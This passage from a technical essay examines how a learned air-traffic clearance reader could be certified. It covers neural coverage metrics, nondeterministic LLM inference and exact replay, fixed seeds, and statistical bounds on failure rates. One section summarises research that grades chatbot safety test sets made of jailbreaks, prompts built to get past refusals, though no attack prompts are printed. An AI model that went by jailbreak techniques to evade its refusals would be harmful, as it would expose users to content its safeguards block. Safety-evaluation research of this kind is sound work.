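neuron coverage = (neurons with *a*(*x*) > *t* for at least one test *x*) / (all neurons)

Others soon refined it. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) puts the main variants into one form. Each criterion defines a list of conditions, and coverage is the share of them that the tests meet. In the table, *N* is the number of neurons, and *low* and *high* are a neuron's smallest and largest activations on the training data.

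| Criterion | Condition that some test *x* must meet | Number of conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage (NC) | *a*(*x*) > *t* | *N* |
| K-multisection coverage (KMNC) | *a*(*x*) falls in a given one of *K* equal sections between *low* and *high* | *K* × *N* |
| Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) | *a*(*x*) > *high*; separately, *a*(*x*) < *low* | 2*N* |
| Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) | *a*(*x*) > *high* | *N* |
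| Top-k coverage (TKNC) | *a*(*x*) is among the *k* largest in its layer | *N* |

The neural version of MC/DC works on pairs of tests. Neurons in one layer play the part of conditions, and neurons in the next layer play the part of decisions. For condition neuron *i* in layer *l* and decision neuron *j* in layer *l* + 1, the team needs two inputs for which

change(*i*) and change(*j*) and no change(*h*) for every other neuron *h* in layer *l*

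For each neuron in a pair, "change" can mean a change of sign or a sufficiently large change of value, which gives four variants: sign-sign, sign-value, value-sign and value-value. Two neighbouring layers with 4,096 neurons each have nearly 17 million pairs between them. For large networks, Usman and colleagues apply the rule to groups of neurons instead.

The neural network version only loosely resembles the original. The alerter's condition A has a meaning, so a reviewer can judge whether an invalid altitude should silence the alert. A pair of tests can show that neuron 812 influences neuron 77 in the next layer, but nobody can judge whether that result is correct, because no requirement specifies whether it should.

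Usman and colleagues computed these measures for several image networks and for TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line from a coarse picture. They expect structural measures to be used in certification because of their similarity to the established ones. That would be hard because neuron coverage, unlike statement coverage, depends on a threshold, and no requirement specifies its value. In their results for the image classifier ResNet20, neuron coverage was 99 percent with a threshold of 0.5 and 14 percent with a threshold of 0.75.

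Full boundary coverage may not be desirable. It would require inputs that push every neuron outside the range of values it produced in training, and for the clearance reader many of those inputs might lie outside the ODD. The standard test sets reached less than 6 percent boundary coverage on every network because they closely resembled the training data, as a good test set for a declared domain probably should.

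Gaps in neuron coverage are also hard to interpret. On 7,386 test pictures, the outputs of about a third of TinyTaxiNet's neurons never rose above zero. NASA's four explanations for gaps in code coverage have no clear counterpart here. An idle neuron may be useless, and Usman and colleagues mention pruning such neurons, but it may equally respond only to a kind of runway missing from the test pictures. The design contains no record of which explanation applies.

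### What the measures find

A coverage measure for networks could still be useful if high coverage were associated with finding faults. *DeepXplore* searches for inputs on which several similar networks disagree, so that at least one is probably wrong, while also trying to increase neuron coverage. The inputs it generated reached 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random ones, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3 percent. These results seem promising, but they don't show how much coverage contributed, because searching for disagreements can find faults by itself.

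Researchers soon began to doubt structural coverage criteria for neural networks. In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues argued that these criteria could be misleading, and Yizhen Dong and colleagues reported only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether neuron coverage was a meaningful measure at all. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes a new way to test networks, states flatly that high coverage does not indicate effective testing.

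Nearly all of this work concerned images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the question for transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They tested NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC and three newer criteria. Two of the newer criteria, NLC and NLC+, measure how the neurons in a layer vary together. The third, causality-aware coverage, counts the links between neurons for which the tests give evidence of causation. The main results cover BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion). The models classified news stories, film reviews, question pairs and sentence pairs, and also translated and summarised text.

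Their most telling experiment separates errors from mere novelty. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies, either noisy or adversarial. The alterations left the model's answer unchanged in the noisy copies, while similar alterations made it wrong in the adversarial ones. In one question, changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer correct, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. If coverage responded to faults, the adversarial copies should have raised it much more than the noisy ones.

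They raised it by only 0.32 percent more, according to the abstract. The discussion of the results gives 0.28 percent, and the gains in the paper's table average about 0.23 percentage points, so the figure is uncertain, but all three are tiny. On decoder models, such as Llama 2, noise raised boundary coverage by 0.216 and errors raised it by 0.221, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated sampling suggests the difference is real for most criteria. NC with a high threshold did better on the same models, gaining 0.041 from errors against 0.019 from noise, and causality-aware coverage gained 0.006 against 0.001. Adding tests sometimes lowered NLC, which is awkward for a metric meant to measure completeness.

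The criteria were better at recognising a varied test set. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample slightly. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 classification cases and 18 of 22 generation cases. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage was also highest for a set drawn from two categories, lower for an equally large set drawn from one, and lowest for a smaller set. This is useful to a team that suspects its 10,000 recordings are the same 500 clearances with different static. A certifier would want more, because a varied test set can still omit the kind of clearance that matters.

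Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for errors. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program generated 10,000 variants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the guided versions, the program kept building on variants that had raised coverage. For the generation tasks, the last column gives the change in BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference text. A larger drop means more damage to the output.

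| Search | Variants that caused an error, of 10,000 | Change in BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,589 | −7.11% |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 | −7.56% |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 | −7.94% |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 | −7.61% |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | −10.65% |

The three criteria together raised the error rate from 15.89 to 20.45 percent, which is the 4.56-point gain reported in the abstract. The introduction gives 3.35 percent, which matches none of these rows. Single criteria added between 0.15 and 2.26 points. The combined gain is useful because it means over a quarter more errors, and a developer looking for faults might gladly accept the extra computation. But DO-178C uses coverage to judge tests that already exist, and for that purpose the small difference between noise and error matters more.

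These experiments are limited because most of the errors came from small changes to single texts, which are unlike a preference learned from one control centre's traffic. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activation over all the input tokens. For a clearance, that would blend the digit that separates 240 from 250 with everything else the controller said.

### Covering concepts that someone has chosen

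Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that counting all neurons is a mistake, because most of what neurons encode is unrelated to the property under test. In their paper that property is "safety", meaning that a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The test sets they want to grade consist of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past those refusals.

They feed the model 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, and record its internal values in four middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these values vary most. Write *h*(*x*) for the internal values on prompt *x*, *μ* for their average over the calibration set and *vⱼ* for direction *j*. The prompt's score on that direction is

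*fⱼ*(*x*) = *vⱼ* · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

Some of the directions are easy to read. On one of them, the highest-scoring prompts concern fake news and manipulated reviews, and on another they concern home-made weapons. Wei and colleagues also sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their scores. They then define six criteria, which have the same form as the ones for neurons:

| Criterion | Condition that some prompt *x* must meet | Number of conditions |
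| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety feature coverage | *fⱼ*(*x*) > 5 | 64 |
| Top-k feature coverage | *fⱼ*(*x*) is among the two strongest scores for *x* | 64 |
| Feature intensity coverage | *fⱼ*(*x*) falls in a given one of ten intensity bins | 640 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | *x* is nearest to the centre of cluster *m* | 32 |
| Pairwise concept coverage | *fᵢ*(*x*) and *fⱼ*(*x*) both exceed 2.5 | 2,016 |
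| Cluster boundary coverage | *x* is nearest to centre *m* but more than 8 units away | 32 |

The main experiment measured how much coverage rose when various kinds of prompts were added to a set of harmful prompts. The figures below are averages over three models of about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5) on two public collections of harmful prompts. The neuron columns average five criteria, including NC and TKNC.

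| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases of existing ones | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |

Harmless prompts raised the average for the neuron criteria more than anything else did, even though they are irrelevant to this property. Most of that rise came from criteria based on the most active neurons. Plain NC barely rose because the original prompts had already brought it to about 100 percent. The harmless prompts also had little effect on RACC. The same was true on a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters, where they added 0.14 percent to RACC on SorryBench and 29.35 percent to the neuron criteria.

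Other tests support the same conclusion. Drawing 100 prompts from ten categories of harm instead of two raised RACC's average by 52 percent and the neuron average by 1 percent. In another test, half the candidate prompts were paraphrases or harmless. On SorryBench, the half of the batches that RACC ranked highest contained 70 percent of the useful prompts, compared with 25 percent under the neuron ranking.

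The evidence that RACC can recognise a successful attack is weaker. Wei and colleagues say that jailbreaks raise coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts at all settings, but in their tests of different settings on Vicuna, jailbreaks usually raised it less. In one case study, the prompt that added most to pairwise concept coverage was a question about protecting user data from hackers. The question touches many of the directions at once without asking for anything harmful.

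The more serious limitation for certification is that somebody must choose the calibration set. A team could calibrate on corrected clearances, similar call signs and heavy static, and might then learn that its tests had neglected corrections. That would restore something like the search for a missing test, and it is close to checking coverage of the declared input domain, except that recordings are grouped by the model's internal values. But nobody would have put "Northair flights that usually get 240" in the calibration set, because nobody knew about the preference. Coverage of the alerter's code exposed a line that no one had thought to look for, but RACC has no equivalent way to expose behavior that nobody anticipated.

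### Many paths from one input

None of these measures accounts for sampling. In the earlier example at *T* = 1, one random number gives flight level 240 and another gives 250, but both draws execute the same statements. The only difference is that the loop searching for the right segment runs one more time for the wrong answer.

The two answers do produce different activations from that point on, because each token feeds into the next step. If the model could choose among just three tokens at each of twenty steps, one recording could lead to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths. A neuron measure that includes the generated tokens records only the path the model took, so running the same test again can change the score. None of the criteria above accounts for the other paths. RACC computes its scores from the prompt, before the model samples any tokens, so it gives the same coverage at a temperature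 of zero as at a temperature of two.

Repeating each test helps cover the more likely paths. With the probabilities from the earlier example, a tester would need to play the recording about 25 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing 250 at least once, and about 70 times for 340. Beyond that, the total probability of the answers that no run has produced matters, and it has to be estimated statistically because neuron counts don't contain that information.

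## Replaying a sampled output exactly

If the clearance reader writes flight level 250 on one run in nine, its developers need to replay that run, first to find the cause and later to check that their correction worked. Replay means running the model again so that it reproduces an earlier output exactly. Reusing the same seed repeats the random draw. But the arithmetic that produces the scores can also vary slightly from run to run, and neither a seed nor a temperature of zero prevents this.

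### Why the scores vary

Computers store numbers to a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 when it is added. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough to affect the rounded result. Similar rounding occurs in language models, because bfloat16, a common number format for them, keeps only eight binary digits, or a little over two decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two orders and gets different results in bfloat16 but the same result in a 32-bit format. A language model computes each score through many such sums, most of them with thousands of terms.

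The order of the additions depends on how the program divides the work. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because a graphics processor (GPU) is most efficient when all its cores are busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the GPU splits it between two cores, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, the GPU has enough work to give each core whole rows, and a core adds the numbers in a row from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The same request can therefore get a slightly different result depending on how many other requests are in the batch.

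In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model's output can vary with the batch size, which changes between runs and which a user can neither see nor control. It also showed that the variation mostly doesn't come from GPU cores finishing in a different order each time, as many engineers used to think. The kernels (the small GPU programs) that generate text normally contain no step that depends on this order, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. Yuan and colleagues found that the type and number of GPUs also affect the output.

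Most rounding differences are harmless because the leading token usually scores well above the next, but at a near-tie they can change which token is chosen. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traces one case to step 280 of an answer, where a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and the two leading tokens changed places. That difference of 0.125 is the smallest that bfloat16 can represent in that range. Sampling with a fixed seed has the same problem at the boundary between two segments. If the random number is 0.8439 and rounding moves the end of the segment for 240 from 0.8440 to 0.8438, the reader writes 250 instead of 240, and every later token depends on the changed one.

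Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a sensible acceptance rule would pass both. In other cases, the answer itself changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server answering 1,319 mathematics problems. The text changed on 790 of them and the final answer on 33. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a mathematics competition in twelve hardware and batch configurations. The standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in the 32-bit format.

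Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so they have many chances to reach a near-tie, while the clearance reader writes about twenty. Qi and colleagues tested a closer match, function calls, which are short and structured like the reader's five fields. Two of 188 calls changed when the make-up of the batch changed. That rate of about 1 percent is a hundred times the reader's limit for wrong levels, although a changed call is not necessarily wrong.

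Exact replay is easier on an aircraft, because the reader could have a computer to itself and always run at a batch size of one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replays exactly. But Qi and colleagues saw outputs vary at a batch size of one until they switched off an attention routine supplied by the GPU's maker, so the team would have to check its own computer.

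### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is batch-invariant if it returns the same bits for a request whatever else is in the batch. Only operations that add up many numbers can break batch invariance, and Thinking Machines Lab identified three kinds in a language model. Normalisation rescales a token's internal values, and it can be made batch-invariant by having one core compute each token's whole sum, even if other cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work the same way at every batch size, which reduces its speed by about 20 percent.

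Attention, which combines information from the earlier tokens, is harder. Its sums grow with the text, so a single core would be too slow, and kernels split the sums into pieces across several cores. An ordinary kernel bases the number of pieces on how many cores are free. It might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and two pieces of 500 the next, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

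With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds with them to do a job that normally took 26.

Within two weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how its developers had put such kernels into SGLang, a widely used serving program, with an average slowdown of 34 percent. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, objected that one request can slow down everyone else's. With eleven requests running, throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415 when a single request needed repeatable output. They and others have since looked for cheaper methods:

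| Source | Method | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gond and colleagues | Generate normally, recheck tokens in groups of fixed size, redo any that differ | Grows with the share of requests that need repeatability |
| Zhao and colleagues | Process each prompt alone, then pad the batch to a fixed size | Throughput 15 to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels |
| Xin and colleagues | Keep the fast kernels, but stop the batch from influencing which one runs | 4 to 17% more time per token than normal serving |
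| Qi and colleagues | Fix the shape of the batch around the protected request | 0.5 to 0.8% more time than ordinary batching, in the cheaper of two versions |

The rows have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Xin and colleagues also measured the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, which took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as normal serving. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature as beta. But a team that tunes its system can now get repeatable output with a modest slowdown, which hardly matters for a reader that writes twenty tokens at a time.

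An assessor would also want to know how reliably a system repeats its output. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as repeatable only if every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state produces the same bits at every position. It reports tests of vLLM and SGLang in two deterministic configurations each. On one Llama model, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On a Gemma model, all four had mismatches, and vLLM failed all 90 comparisons in which it split a long prompt into different chunks. That model isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so the result doesn't prove there is a bug, but it is a reason not to assume that a deterministic configuration works for every model.

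Qin and colleagues then built an engine with a machine-checked proof that neither scheduling nor the reuse of stored results can change a request's scores. The engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The traditional regime works well here because a team can write repeatability as a requirement, trace it to ordinary code and verify it. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave as expected and, like the less demanding methods, it covers only one fixed configuration. A result from a data-centre GPU may therefore not replay on the aircraft's computer, which is another reason to test on that computer.

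### What a replay record must hold

To repeat a run, the team needs a record of everything that influenced it. Suppose that the clearance reader can also look up radio frequencies in the aircraft's navigation database, to check what it heard. Its record would need at least the following:

| Item | What to keep for the clearance reader | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | An archived copy and its checksum | A different version computes different scores |
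| Software | Versions of the serving program, kernels, compiler and drivers; the number format | Sums run in another order or round differently |
| Hardware | Type and number of processors, and how they share the model | The same |
| Full input | The audio as the model received it, the standing instructions, any earlier messages | A written transcript leaves out the static |
| Seed | The seed and the random generator's position at the start of the request | The draws differ |
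| Sampler settings | Temperature, cut-off for unlikely tokens, stopping rule | The segments have different boundaries |
| Tool responses | Each query to the database and its reply | The database may have changed since |

If the kernels aren't batch-invariant, the record must also describe the batch.

Fixing the seed may not reproduce an output if several requests share one random generator, because each request's draws depend on how many numbers the others have already used. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each request its own generator state. LMSYS replaced the standard sampling routine with one that computes its random noise from the seed, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

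*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both the sampler settings the user requested and those the program actually sent. It also warns that recorded tool responses are not enough if the model sends a different query the second time. An exact replay would send the same queries, but a rerun with corrected software might not, so the team needs a rule for queries that have no recorded response.

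None of this helps an applicant who uses a model on someone else's server. The supplier may change the model without changing its name, which is why the auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the model that the researcher requested and the one that the supplier reports. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, promises no exact replay of such models: "Re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment." An applicant who can't keep the weights from changing can't do configuration control, the part of the old trace that carries over best to a learned model.

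Investigators can learn a good deal from a record even when they can't rerun the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) takes some steps of a run from the record and executes the others with new code. After an incident, the clearance reader's team could feed the recorded answer, 250, into a revised display program and see whether the program now raised a warning. In a benchmark of six recorded failures with simulated model calls, *Chronicle*'s tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code every time. Outside aviation, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that others can reconstruct how the system functioned (*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, 2026). A good log could meet that requirement without exact replay.

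### The argument from a fixed seed

Once replay works, someone is likely to propose fixing the seed permanently as a shortcut to certification. The reader's output *F*(*x*, *s*) depends on the input *x* and the seed *s*, so with *s* fixed it depends on *x* alone, as the altitude alerter's does. They would argue that regulators have approved deterministic programs for decades, so the randomness should be no obstacle.

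The first half of this is correct and useful. A test that fails will fail again when rerun. After a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as a tidier display program, the team can compare old and new results bit for bit. Investigators can rerun the clearance that preceded an incident. Repeatability also matters to a team that wants to qualify a model as a development tool.

The table below shows the limits of what a passed test proves. The controller assigns flight level 240 in all three recordings. At the step where the reader writes the level, seed A gives the random number 0.30, seed B gives 0.80 and seed C gives 0.91. The probabilities in the first row are the earlier ones for *T* = 1, and the others are invented.

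| Recording | Probability of 240, 250, 340 | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Descend flight level two four zero" | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 240 | 240 | 250 | 240 |
| "Make your level two four zero" | 0.75, 0.18, 0.07 | 240 | 250 | 250 | 240 |
| First wording, heavy static | 0.42, 0.50, 0.08 | 240 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

With seed B, the team can replay the first recording a thousand times and get a thousand passes, but these count as only one observation. The rephrased clearance fails every time. If the alerter sounds at 301 feet, a reviewer can see from its code that 302 feet takes the same branch, but nothing in the reader's code connects the first wording of the clearance with the second.

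A pass with one seed is also weak evidence about other seeds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared a single run with the combined verdict of five seeds on whether a model refused harmful requests. The single run matched the combined verdict in 98.7 percent of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. *PROOF* (2026) tested 18 models with 20 seeds and a range of sampler settings, and accuracy differed from the baseline by between −15.68 and +9.26 points. A certificate that depends on tests with one seed and one group of settings has to name both.

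Fixing the seed doesn't lower the failure rate on average either. Earlier, *q*(*x*) stood for the probability that one run on input *x* gives a wrong level, and *P* for the failure probability over the whole ODD. With a fixed seed *s*, each input either always fails or always passes, so *q*ₛ(*x*) is 1 or 0. Averaged over all seeds, *q*ₛ(*x*) is just *q*(*x*), and therefore

average of *P*ₛ over seeds = Σₓ *D*(*x*) *q*(*x*) = *P*

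A team that picks a seed without testing it can expect the same failure rate as before. The rephrased clearance used to fail one time in four, and now it fails either every time or never. The team could instead try many seeds and ship the best, which would be seed A here. But some of seed A's advantage may be luck with these recordings, and the team would have to test it on new ones to find out how much.

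Qin and colleagues make the general point with an extreme case. An engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic.

### Shipping with one seed or with greedy decoding

A team that wants repeatable behaviour in service would do better to use greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) than a fixed seed. A fixed seed sometimes selects an option the model rates as less probable, for reasons unrelated to the clearance, as seed B does in the second row. Variation is undesirable in a flight level, although Gond and colleagues note that it benefits creative work, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference more broadly.

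With repeatable arithmetic, either choice removes the difficulty that comes from sampling. But the reader is still learned, its output is still partly open-ended, and it still has a failure probability because nobody knows which clearance comes next.

Greedy decoding can lower a model's scores. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compares it with sampling at a temperature of 0.6. For one family of mathematics models, the average scores differed by no more than 1.7 points. For a reasoning model, they were 12 to 18 points lower with greedy decoding, which made the model repeat itself endlessly. A reader that writes five short fields is less prone to this, but the team still has to test the setting it means to ship, because test results from a sampled version don't carry over.

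The team also gives up a warning signal. If the sampled reader processes the heavy-static recording three times with independent draws, all three runs give the same level with probability 0.42³ + 0.50³ + 0.08³, or about 20 percent. In the other 80 percent of cases, the disagreement could alert the pilot. A greedy reader gives 250 all three times, and so does a reader that restarts from seed B. A pilot who presses "read again" would see the same wrong level and might take it as confirmation.

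The program can provide part of this signal without sampling, because it still computes the probabilities. It could flag any level whose probability is below 0.9, which would catch the recording with static, where 250 has a probability of only 0.50. The flag would need its own tests, since a learned model can also give a wrong level a probability of 0.99.

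## Bounding the failure rate by statistical testing

Replay lets a team investigate one error, but the requirement "at most 1 wrong flight level in 10,000 clearances" applies to all the clearances the reader will receive in service. To gather evidence that the reader meets it, the team can randomly sample clearances from those it is likely to receive, run the reader once on each, and count the wrong levels. If there are none, the team can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from the number of clearances tested.

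### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that the reader writes a wrong level with probability *p* on a randomly drawn clearance. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team needs enough tests that a reader exactly at the limit would probably fail at least one. By convention, such a reader may slip through at most 5 percent of the time:

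(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 tests, or about 30,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the team needs about 46,000.

The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test this long would finish without a failure at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on what the assessors had reason to believe before the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

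A good reader can fail such a test by bad luck. The team can reduce that risk by allowing a failure or two and testing for longer. The last column below is for a reader whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that the better reader passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

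The team has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and then continues to 47,400, a bad reader gets two chances to pass and the confidence falls below 95 percent.

Running 30,000 tests at one second per recording takes about eight hours of computing. Collecting and transcribing the recordings would take far longer, and the transcripts would have to be more accurate than the system being tested.

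### Failure rates too low to test

For a catastrophic failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same formula requires about 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, which is 342,000 years on one unit or 342 years on a thousand.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined possible ways around this problem. Their example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the system just meets that requirement, testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

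One workaround is to extrapolate with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rate as it falls while testers find and fix faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the curve to the required rate, assuming that it would keep its shape. On that assumption, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

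Redundancy is the other way to get around this limit on testing. Three teams write the program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as long as testing the whole system. Three clearance readers would probably also fail together, because heavy static is hard for all of them.

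Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in testing. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the wait for a first failure shrinks to 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because such systems are rarely real-time and someone still has to judge every answer.

The clearance reader is such a system, since it receives about ten clearances an hour and could process one in a second. If an undetected wrong level were catastrophic and the pilot missed one wrong level in a hundred, the limit would be 10⁻⁸ per clearance, which would take 300 million error-free tests to demonstrate. A thousand computers could run them in three and a half days, but the team would need 300 million clearances with almost no mistakes in their transcripts.

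Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same shift in general terms. Fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the limit now comes from doubts about the test equipment and about how passes and failures are judged. The paper revisits their well-known argument about ultra-high reliability, which people often cite for a hard ceiling of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They deny having set one. The ceiling depends on the system and on the evidence that can be collected about it.

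### What the assessor believed beforehand

That earlier argument, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Take an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

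*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a one-in-six chance of running another 5,000. To have an even chance of running a further billion hours without a failure, it must first complete a billion failure-free hours of testing.

A stronger starting belief would help, but it needs evidence, such as the maker's record. If all *n* of the maker's earlier products met their targets, an observer who again starts from ignorance would give the next one a probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) of meeting its target. Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent, far too low to support a claim about 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini add that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are, so even this figure may be too high.

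An assessor can seldom defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates, and a convenient choice of distribution may contain assumptions that nobody intended. In later work, Zhao, Salako and their co-authors use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a partial statement from the assessor, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000". The method then takes the least favourable result from all the distributions that fit the statement.

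For the clearance reader, with no errors in *n* tests, the worst case is easy to find. Write *θ* for the prior confidence, *ε* for the rate it refers to and *p* for the limit. The least favourable distribution puts the whole of *θ* exactly at *ε*, and the rest just above *p*, where a bad reader is hardest to expose. The probability that the reader meets its limit is then

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

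If a team starts with 80 percent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, about 17,300 error-free tests raise that confidence to 95 percent. If it starts with 50 percent, it needs about 32,700 tests. That is slightly more than the classical bound requires with no prior belief, though the classical bound supports a weaker kind of claim. Good prior evidence could therefore nearly halve the testing, but it can do very little at 10⁻⁹ per hour. There, 100,000 hours of testing without a failure would raise an 80 percent belief only to about 80.002 percent, so the assessor would in effect be certifying the prior belief.

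Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, change the question. They ask how likely a system is to get through a given period without a mishap, and they let the assessor assign a probability *P* that it has no dangerous faults at all. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far, and *k* the length of the future period as a multiple of the past one. The chance of no mishap is

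[*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*^(1 + *k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*]

with *x* again set to its least favourable value. For *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, that value is about 0.69. The fault is rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far, but common enough that it will probably show up in the next five periods. The result is still 94 percent, where the observer without prior beliefs had one chance in six.

This gain is real, but it depends on a high *P*, which Bishop and his co-authors consider plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but not for complex control functions that depend on machine learning. A freely sampled model has no chance of perfection, so its *P* is zero. They also offer a version that only requires the failure rate to be too small to matter over the period in question. That doesn't suit the clearance reader either, because its requirement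 allows one error in every 10,000 clearances, which would mean several errors a day across a busy fleet.

Even where the method fits, a single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. A growing fleet also uses up confidence faster. With *k* = 5 and a constant number of vehicles, one year without a mishap supports five more years of operation. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, that year supports only about another year and a half.

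### Thirty runs of the same clearance

The bound requires independent tests, and repeated runs on the same recording are not independent because they share its accent, static and wording. If a team runs a sampled model 30 times on each of 1,000 recordings, it therefore cannot count 30,000 passes as 30,000 independent tests, even though the model can answer the same recording differently each time.

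As before, let *q*(*x*) be the chance of a wrong level on clearance *x*, and *D*(*x*) the share of such clearances in service. If the team draws *n* recordings and runs each *m* times with fresh random numbers, the chance of seeing no error at all is

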